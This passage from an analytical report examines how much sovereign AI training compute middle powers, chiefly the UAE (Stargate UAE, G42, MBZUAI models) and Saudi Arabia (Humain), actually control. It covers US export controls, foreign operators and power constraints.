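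*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) records who operates, or provides cloud services from, 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects confirmed to have domestic operators made up 11% of total investment.

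These figures are rough. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and excluding that part raises the American share to about 75%. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals of May 2025.

Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies. Both France and the United States can therefore claim authority over a data centre in France run by an American company. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American authority could extend to about 76% of the world's computing power, assuming that 54% is on American soil. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 72% on American soil, the same method gives about 85%. Richardson and colleagues add that whether a legal claim gives a state control also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation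 and agreements between governments.

A ranking of countries can reverse depending on which levels of the supply chain it covers. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) rates countries on six parts of the supply chain, including energy and minerals, and places Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the same "partially sovereign" group as South Korea and Japan, ahead of the EU and the United Kingdom. A few European countries rank ahead of the Gulf states when the measure is the nationality of cloud operators. That measure is the better guide to who can train a model, because a country with oil and gas still needs someone willing to run the cluster.

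### What the CNAS index counts

The broadest list of government projects is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), first published in April. It leaves out the United States and China and covers projects announced or active since December 2022. To be included, a project needs three things:

- Government support, in the form of both a document (a law, contract or memorandum, for example) and a contribution such as money, land, tax credits or computing time.
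- A stated aim of building up domestic AI as a strategic asset.
- A public investment of at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. Where the budget is secret, CNAS judges the scale from other evidence.

The computers in an infrastructure project have to be in the country or its region. A deal with a foreign vendor counts only if a state body signs it, invests in it or pays for it.

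CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index listed 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of the year, and 80% of those involved infrastructure.

Most sovereign AI projects depend on foreign companies. According to the August update of CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 63% of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, down from 69% in April. American companies take part in about four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all projects. Nvidia alone supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

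The money is far more concentrated than the projects. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90%. Elsewhere, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. At $15,000 per H100-equivalent a year, that would rent perhaps 20,000 H100-equivalents for one year.

The fall from 69% to 63% could reflect growing independence or just what projects disclose. CNAS defines a partner as any organisation whose technology a project critically depends on, with or without a formal partnership. By that definition, almost every project that uses American chips should have an American partner. Yet the entry for A.X K1, a large South Korean language model, lists only Korean partners, although its developers trained it on Nvidia chips.

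CNAS warns that its investment totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, and that its sources often don't distinguish between them. A project's budget is also an unreliable guide to how many chips it has. The index gives a budget of $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which has just over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Even at $50,000 each, the chips would cost about $200 million, so most of the budget must pay for something else. The same entry names an Abu Dhabi government department as the lead sponsor, but the "sovereign" cloud's provider and operator is Oracle, an American company.

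The index also does not record who owns the chips or holds the credentials, and it omits private campuses without government support, however large. It is good evidence that governments want their own AI and that most of them buy it from American companies, but it doesn't show how many chips any of them could use to train a model.

### How American export law follows a chip

American export controls cover most leading AI chips, even those that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to a third country. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or from American designs. The controls also cover re-exports and transfers within a country, so they can still bind a buyer who wants to resell the chips.

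The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who needs a licence for advanced AI chips, based on both the destination country and the user. Of the nine candidates, only the UAE and Saudi Arabia are in a country group that requires a licence, and BIS has granted licences for their national companies, G42 and Humain. The other seven can generally import the chips without one.

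The licence requirement depends on where the user of the chips has its headquarters. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming this rule.

A licence can also carry conditions that still apply after the chips are delivered. In a January 2026 rule for one class of exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security required buyers to screen customers so that banned parties could not use the chips remotely. Applicants also had to list remote users with links to eight named countries, including China and Russia. These conditions give the American government a say in who uses a data centre, but they don't by themselves stop the owner from training a model.

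The general rules nearly became much stricter. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that capped how much computing power most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations, although many accounts call this announcement a repeal, until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

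That document also introduced new controls on renting out chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 BIS had not counted selling computing power over a network as an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

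Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the regulators' unit of chip performance. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the invented site's computing capacity. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers years after buying the chips, in which case the owner or operator may need the licence.

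The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can fill a data centre in Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one. None of the nine candidates is on this list, but BIS can add countries to it. If it added one of them, the exemption would favour hosted compute over nationally owned compute there.

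The December 2026 rules are fairly permissive for a lab in Paris or Seoul that wants to train its own model, but they could change while a data centre is being built, which takes up to two years. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule after four months and introduced its own controls eighteen months later.

### The case for hosting anyway

Many analysts think that a country gains from hosting data centres even if foreign companies control every chip. The World Bank finds that well-planned local data centres can bring growth, jobs and more digital sovereignty. Hawkins and colleagues think they can make a country's supply of computing power more secure, though they consume energy, water and land. Brookings (2026) regards complete sovereignty as unrealistic and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies, reduces the ones it can and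 spreads the rest among several partners. CSET adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

Foreign operators also tend to run their projects well. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks in 12% of foreign operators' projects, and they suggest that a working data centre under a foreign operator may sometimes be worth more than a national one that struggles. This argument is strong if the aim is to give hospitals and companies access to AI, but weaker if the aim is to train a model that no foreign government can stop.

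The claim about leverage is harder to judge, because both sides expect to gain it. The host controls a campus's permits, taxes and electricity, and a company that has spent billions on the campus can't easily move it. But American strategists recommend building data centres abroad because they expect the United States to gain leverage. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will have "critical leverage" over the rules for its use. Egan wants the United States to offer its partners computing power below the frontier, and to reduce their demand for frontier-scale computing of their own. A host may expect its American data centres to grow into an independent frontier programme, but at least some people in Washington hope to prevent that.

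Skills and tax revenue depend on the terms of the deal. People who keep a data centre cool and replace its broken chips learn a useful trade, but not how to train a model. The Bennett School's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) warns that in Britain, investment in infrastructure gives "temporary access to technology rather than lasting capacity" unless local AI companies also find customers at home. Some governments attract these projects with land grants and tax credits, which give up part of the tax revenue in advance.

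A government that hosts a data centre has one good opportunity to bargain, before the chips arrive. A tenth of a one-gigawatt campus would hold as many chips as the whole invented site. If the government obtained ownership of that tenth, ran it with its own administrators and shared it with no other customers, it would have enough chips for goal A. Once the foreign tenant has moved in, the government has little to offer in return except a promise not to cut off the power.

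## United Arab Emirates: the Abu Dhabi campus and the chips G42 owns

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. If it had as many chips per gigawatt as OpenAI's fleet, it would hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than all the middle powers together seem to have now. G42, the Emirati AI company in charge of building it, is very close to the state. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala backs it.

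The UAE therefore has money, land and a company that does what the government wants, but it may not be able to use the campus.

### Stargate UAE

The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Under the plan described in mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its GB300 chips, and Cisco provides networking and security. The Japanese investment company SoftBank is also a partner. G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, and its subsidiary Khazna is constructing them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips.

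Published cost estimates for the gigawatt vary widely. Reuters puts it at $30 billion (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. A press release gives a figure of up to $10 billion (*Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country*, IT Business Net, 2026), which would pay for little more than the first 200 megawatts at Epoch AI's estimated cost.

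The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026, but by early December nobody seems to have announced that they were running. A year earlier, Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, expected them in the third quarter of 2026. By June the date had become "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) noted that G42 still had not named a month.

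Epoch AI's entry, last updated on 23 November, shows no working chips and projects 200 megawatts for December. The evidence for this projection is thin. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows the two buildings only partly built, and the group estimated the date by comparing them with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which is more than a year late. Still, this phase is clearly under construction, and a delay of some months would not affect a training run in 2030.

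The other 800 megawatts are much less certain. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's median estimate for completion is January 2028, but the latest image it used, from November 2025, showed no clear sign of further buildings.

Chips could also arrive more slowly than buildings go up. Epoch AI cites reports of export agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. A gigawatt of capacity takes roughly 500,000 of these chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026), a Middle East Institute memo. At that rate, filling the cluster would take five years, until around 2030. Newer, faster chips would shorten this.

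The remaining 4 gigawatts of the campus are only a pledge. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with the American companies Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

### What the cluster could train

The market research firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, as The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reports. Two hundred megawatts would therefore run about 1,430 servers, or 103,000 chips. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which is how Epoch AI arrives at 253,000 H100-equivalents for this phase. At 40% utilisation, their total over 90 days would be:

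253,000 × 3.1×10^21 ≈ 8×10^26 FLOP

That is more than the 5×10^26 FLOP assumed earlier for a top training run at the end of 2026, which this phase could finish in 57 days. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt campus to hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, eight times as many as this phase on five times the power, presumably because later buildings would get newer chips. The full campus could perform about 6×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the leaders' training runs grow slowly, at 2.5× a year, that is twice the compute needed for goal B (staying a year behind) and about a third of the compute needed for goal C (matching the leaders of 2030).

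So if location were all that counted, the UAE could expect to host a frontier-scale training run as early as 2027.

### Who controls it

The five questions from the previous section have fairly clear answers here:

| Question | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| Who owns the land and power supply? | Emirati bodies; G42 pays for the buildings |
| Who owns the chips? | Probably G42 |
| Who operates the cluster? | OpenAI and Oracle |
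| Who has contracted for its use? | OpenAI |
| Whose law binds the owner and supplier? | Emirati law binds G42; American law binds Nvidia and both operators, and American export controls cover the chips |

G42 probably owns the chips, but it can't decide how they are used. An Emirati lab would need OpenAI to give up capacity and the operators to set up the job before it could train on them. If the government seized the site, it would lose the operators' engineers.

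The wider campus has a similar rule. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), its computing resources are "reserved for US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers". The department gave no percentages. An Emirati cloud company might win approval, but the two governments agreed to regulate access together, so Washington would have a say in the decision. The safest assumption is that American companies will get all of Stargate UAE and most of the capacity built after it.

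The partners designed the campus more for serving users than for training models. The Commerce Department described a regional platform from which American companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, called Stargate UAE "a new standard for digital sovereignty", but the benefit he described was that Emirati agencies and businesses could connect their data to the world's most advanced models. This is access to other people's models, and an American company would still decide whether to provide it. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, talks about exporting AI services, though EconoTimes points out that the company has named no overseas customers and published no revenue forecast.

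In return for this access, the UAE provided land and agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* to make ChatGPT available nationwide. In November 2026, OpenAI signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20–30 billion. An investor that large would have some influence over OpenAI but still wouldn't hold the credentials to the cluster.

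### The chips licensed to G42

The UAE's best chance of training a frontier model independently lies in chips that G42 both owns and operates. On 19 November 2025, the American government authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same permission, and the limit applies to each company separately (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

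Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Bureau of Industry and Security monitors their compliance. The department had not published those requirements or set a delivery timetable by January 2026, when Soliman urged it to publish the requirements. Soliman considers the sale modest but important as a precedent because it created the legal mechanism for much larger ones.

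Thirty-five thousand GB300s are equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. Their servers need around 70 megawatts, and the chips could perform 2.7×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would take 33 days. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take five and a half months, well within the nine-month limit.

However, G42 may put these chips into Stargate UAE, in which case OpenAI would use them and the licence would not give an Emirati lab any more chips to train on. They would fill about a third of Stargate's first 200 megawatts, and Al Mubarak presented the licence as progress on that project. The department's announcement did not specify a site.

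Other national clusters are small. In December 2025 Al Mubarak put the country's total at a "couple of thousand" chips, presumably leaving out those of American cloud companies. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which Oracle operates, has only about twice that many. In July 2026 an organisation called Innovation City opened what it calls the country's first sovereign AI data centre, which uses Nvidia's B200 chips, according to CairoScene's *Innovation City Launches UAE's First Sovereign AI Data Centre* (2026).

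The table below compares what each group of chips could train in 90 days. The rows may overlap, so they can't be added together. Where the chip type is uncertain, the figures assume GB300s, so they are upper limits.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Couple of thousand", December 2025 | 5,000 | 1.6×10^25 | Not stated |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | 10,000 | 3×10^25 | Oracle |
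| G42's licensed chips | 88,000 | 2.7×10^26 | G42, if it keeps them out of Stargate UAE |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 8×10^26 | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 2 million | 6×10^27 | OpenAI and Oracle |

If G42 keeps its 35,000 chips for itself, the UAE will have more than enough for goal A (matching the best models of late 2026), even on the cautious estimate of 50,000 H100-equivalents. Even assuming slow growth, the final run alone for goal B would take almost ten times as many chips as G42's licence allows. The UAE would then need either several more licences of this size or a large share of Stargate UAE.

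### What Emirati labs have trained

The UAE has trained large language models for longer than most middle powers. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was the largest open-weight model available. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon.

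A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in pretraining as:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on rented machines, using an estimated 4×10^24 FLOP. That is perhaps a fifth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4, then at the frontier. The institute's later Falcon models, up to the end of 2025, were much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters.

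The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, has since taken the lead with its K2 series. The first K2 model had 65 billion parameters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that training it took about 35% less computation than Meta's Llama 2 70B. By the same rule, that puts it near 5×10^23 FLOP, well below Falcon 180B.

Its successor has 70 billion parameters, and *K2-V2* (2025) compares it with older models of similar size. After extra training on reasoning, it scored 91% on a test of competition mathematics, against 59% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was more than a year old by then. The mathematics comparison favors K2-V2 because of the extra training, before which it scored only 28%. On a broad test of knowledge, K2-V2 scored 75% and Qwen scored 86%.

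In January 2026 MBZUAI, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras released a reasoning model built on K2-V2. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls it the institute's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model, on the grounds that it is open from end to end. "Sovereign" here refers to openness and to who developed the model. The university is more independent for having trained its own base model, because nobody can withdraw it, but this doesn't affect who controls the chips.

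The current flagship is K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI (2026) launched on 3 September 2026 as a family of six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the model card from the university's Institute of Foundation Models, gives its scores beside those of other models. GLM 5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model with twice as many parameters:

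| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA, a rating like those in chess) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,584 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 8.6% | 20.9% | 16.9% |

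K2 Horizon is better described as a good open-weight model, somewhat behind the best Chinese ones, than as competitive with closed frontier models, which is how IFM describes it. It comes fairly close to the closed models in the table on routine tasks but falls far behind them in physics, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, is not Anthropic's largest model. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* supports this assessment, giving K2 Horizon 31 points on its index of model ability, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models.

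The smaller models perform unevenly. MBZUAI counts its 32-billion-parameter version among the most capable of its kind, but Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* lists scores for an early version that are far below those of a slightly smaller Qwen model. On Terminal-Bench, the early version scored 37% and the Qwen model scored 80%.

MBZUAI's announcement doesn't state how much computation training took, but the rule of thumb allows a rough estimate. With 23 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, pretraining would take about 3×10^24 FLOP. Even with 100 trillion tokens, an enormous amount, it would take only 1.4×10^25. Reinforcement learning adds to this, but the total is probably well below 10^26 and may not be much larger than Falcon 180B's in 2023. Over the same three years, the leading developers' largest training runs grew perhaps 25-fold.

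This is encouraging for goal A, because the university has approached the performance of good commercial models with a small fraction of the computing power that G42's licence would provide. It is weaker evidence of independence, because MBZUAI named the companies that serve K2 Horizon to users, including Cerebras and Amazon, but not the owner or location of the machines that trained it. Two of the institute's three offices are also outside the UAE, in Silicon Valley and Paris.

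### The Iran war and the redesign

Until 2026 the Gulf states promoted themselves to data-centre builders as safe places with cheap energy. In February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

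In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the site, whose location the partners had not made public, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been targeted by Iran.

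The UAE is revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus as a result, according to a Reuters report based on six anonymous sources and carried by The Straits Times on 11 September. Four of the sources expect a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials are considering putting some of the centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Stargate UAE's first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection.

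G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review". The two accounts are compatible, since G42 could build the first phase on schedule while the government revises the plans for the rest. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) also reported that construction continued throughout the war, with measures to protect workers at the height of the conflict. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and dates, so Epoch AI's estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt now looks optimistic.

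Dispersal would make little difference to the campus's main business, answering users' questions, because a data centre does that about as well alone as next to twenty others. A large training run, however, slows down when its chips are far apart, so spreading out the remaining 4 gigawatts would make them safer but less useful for goals B and C. It would hardly affect goal A, because all 35,000 of G42's licensed chips would fit into a single building the size of those at Stargate UAE, which are about 100 megawatts each. A government that wanted to protect one national training cluster could afford to put that building inside a mountain.

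An attack would also do less harm to a model than to the chips, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. A lab that kept copies elsewhere could resume training if it had other machines, which the UAE would probably have to request from an American company.

### Strain on the power grid

The plan would need large amounts of nuclear, solar and gas power. The press release in IT Business Net comes from a company with a commercial interest, but its arithmetic is easy to check. It assumes that cooling and other overheads add 18% to the power the chips use. At full load, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would then consume 2.1 terawatt-hours a year, the full gigawatt 10.3 and the 5-gigawatt campus 51.7. The whole country used 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the campus would add 30% to national demand. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts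 the increase at a quarter, which is the result for 5 gigawatts without overheads.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects all data centres in the UAE to use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 3 in 2025. Stargate UAE alone would use 7.2 terawatt-hours a year at 70% load. According to the press release, the forecast covers the ordinary growth of data centres that rent space to banks, telecom firms and cloud companies, and a giant AI campus doesn't fit that pattern. Either the forecast is too low or the cluster won't be finished and running at that load by 2030.

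Average figures also understate how hard it would be to power the campus at the worst hours. On an August night, air conditioners run hard across the emirate while the solar farms produce nothing, so Abu Dhabi would need enough nuclear and gas plants, or batteries, to supply the AI load as well. One gigawatt, or 6% of national demand, seems manageable, but five would require a national programme to build power stations.

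A purely Emirati training cluster would need little of the country's electricity. With the same overheads, G42's 35,000 chips would draw about 80 megawatts and use 0.7 terawatt-hours a year, equal to 0.4% of national consumption in 2025.

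## Saudi Arabia: Humain's data centres and their foreign tenants

Saudi Arabia's AI plans depend mostly on one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, founded it in May 2025 to build data centres, rent out computing power and develop Arabic models. Humain has since announced gigawatts of capacity, but the Nvidia chips in its own cloud drew 1.1 megawatts in September 2026.

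PIF owned all of Humain in early 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has signed a non-binding agreement to buy what EnterpriseAM calls a "significant minority stake". Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts that stake at 49%. In October, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) still named PIF as the owner. Because the state also controls Aramco, the ownership split affects Humain's funding more than its control.

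Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the company said in September it was on track to meet this timeline, despite the war with Iran. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives 2.2 gigawatts instead of 1.9, apparently from secondary websites. The company's own figure is better, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, also gave 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

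1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.7 million H100-equivalents if Saudi Arabia fitted as many chips per gigawatt as OpenAI's fleet does. That is twice as many as the final run for goal B (staying a year behind the leaders) would need if the leaders' runs grow slowly. But Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) cites a forecast that the whole country will have only 1 gigawatt by 2030, including ordinary data centres. It had 467 megawatts in early 2026.

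### What is running

Humain launched its Nvidia-based cloud at a Riyadh technology conference at the start of September. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reports that customers were already using more than 90% of its 1.1 megawatts of capacity. One customer, the Ministry of Commerce, uses the cloud for inspections and fraud detection.

EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the 14 megawatts of B300 systems in Humain's next order at about 6,000 chips. At that ratio, the 1.1 megawatts is about 470 chips, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s if a B300 is roughly as fast as a GB300. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 4×10^24 FLOP, as much as training the UAE's Falcon 180B took in 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than six years.

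Humain also has AMD chips in use, but AMD (2026) does not disclose how many. Humain's Arabic chatbot, Humain Chat, runs on chips from the American company Groq, according to the trade magazine Capacity. MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* reports that Humain has started installing Qualcomm racks. Groq and Qualcomm designed these chips to run finished models, so the chips would add little to a training run.

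All of this is well behind schedule. In 2025 Amin planned to open a 50-megawatt data centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips in 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. Humain also expected to open two 100-megawatt sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, early in 2026, but later postponed them to the second quarter. In September it announced far less capacity than it had planned.

Amin has responded to doubts about delivery by saying that the AMD systems demonstrate Humain's ability "to build, operate and deliver advanced AI infrastructure at scale". They show that Humain can get licensed chips into the country and working, but they are not evidence of scale unless we know how many there are. Amin has also pointed to demand. Particle.news' *Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out*, an aggregator's summary, reports him saying that Humain has sold everything it has built or is building, and that roughly 1% of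 its customers are inside Saudi Arabia. This is good for Humain's rental business, but it means that nearly all the chips a national lab could use already have a foreign user.

### Who the capacity is for

In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with a cluster of 18,000 GB300 chips, and described the project partly as infrastructure for sovereign AI models. By November Humain had found a partner for those chips, xAI (now SpaceXAI). The press release *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA* describes the cluster as the start of a site of at least 500 megawatts, which would help to train future versions of xAI's Grok. The 18,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 64 days, but the model would be American. Nothing published since seems to show how much of the site has been built.

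Amazon's part of the plan is also mostly hosted compute. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) describes a planned "AI Zone" in Riyadh with up to 150,000 chips, both Nvidia's and Amazon's own, which the two companies would "provide, deploy and manage". According to Humain's press release, Amazon alone would deploy and manage them. If all the chips were GB300s, they would draw about 290 megawatts. According to Dent's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (2026), the deal was for a 50-megawatt zone as of September 2026, so the first stage may be about a sixth of the original plan.

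In October 2026 Humain announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity. According to EconoTimes, 14 megawatts of B300s would start to arrive in late 2026, and 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, would follow in mid-2027. Of those 70 megawatts, 50 would go to an unnamed American customer and 20 to Humain's own cloud. The Rubin projects still need final agreements. Humain's target for its cloud is 35.1 megawatts by 2027, which equals the 1.1 already running plus the 14 of B300s and the 20 of Rubins.

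The main agreements stood as follows in late 2026:

| Partner | Announced size | Main user | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW or more | xAI | Pledged; progress unclear |
| AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Luma AI for the first 100 MW | Some AMD chips running; next 250 MW due from late 2027 |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Together AI and its customers | Pledged in August 2026 |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW | Not stated | First racks being installed |
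| Amazon | 50 MW, perhaps rising to 150,000 chips | Amazon's cloud customers | Pledged |
| Nvidia, for an American customer | 50 MW | Unnamed | Awaiting final agreement |
| Nvidia, for Humain's cloud | 35.1 MW by 2027 | Saudi ministries and companies, among others | 1.1 MW running |
| Groq | Not stated | Humain Chat and other services | Running |

These sizes add up to about 2.1 gigawatts, a little more than Humain's target for 2030, though some may overlap. Less than 2% of the total is Nvidia capacity for Humain's own cloud.

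The AMD venture is the best prospect for a larger national run. Humain leads it, and AMD and Cisco hold only minority stakes, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Datamation's *AMD, Cisco, and HUMAIN Launch AI Joint Venture* (2025) reports that Luma AI, an American video-generation company, contracted for all of the first 100 megawatts. No customer has been named for most of the rest. Even if Luma's 100 megawatts came out of the 250 due from late 2027, the other 150 would hold about 135,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three weeks. However, the venture is already behind schedule, as AMD (2025) expected in November 2025 that it would begin operations in 2026.

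Most of these data centres haven't been built yet. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). 界面新闻's *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作，启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026) gives 2028 as the opening date.

Humain's largest project is a planned 6-gigawatt campus at Al-Saad, about 130 kilometres east of Riyadh. MEED Projects' *Humain* recorded no progress there as of May 2026. Humain put the campus's first 100-megawatt data centre out to tender only in October, with an option to double its capacity (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). Large sites can be built in under two years, so several hundred megawatts by 2030 seems realistic. To reach 1.9 gigawatts by then, Humain would have to start building nearly all of the rest by late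 2028.

### What Humain's licensed chips could train

In November 2025, Humain received the same American licence as G42, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, with the same security and reporting conditions. If Humain kept all these chips for itself, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 33 days, as G42 could. But if the 18,000 chips for xAI count towards the limit, Humain would have only 17,000 left, and the same run would take 68 days.

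Humain's plans already exceed the licence. The xAI cluster and the October order total 45,000 Nvidia chips, not counting AMD's, and a Rubin chip is faster than a GB300. Humain needs further permission from the US government unless its American tenants import some of these chips under their own licences.

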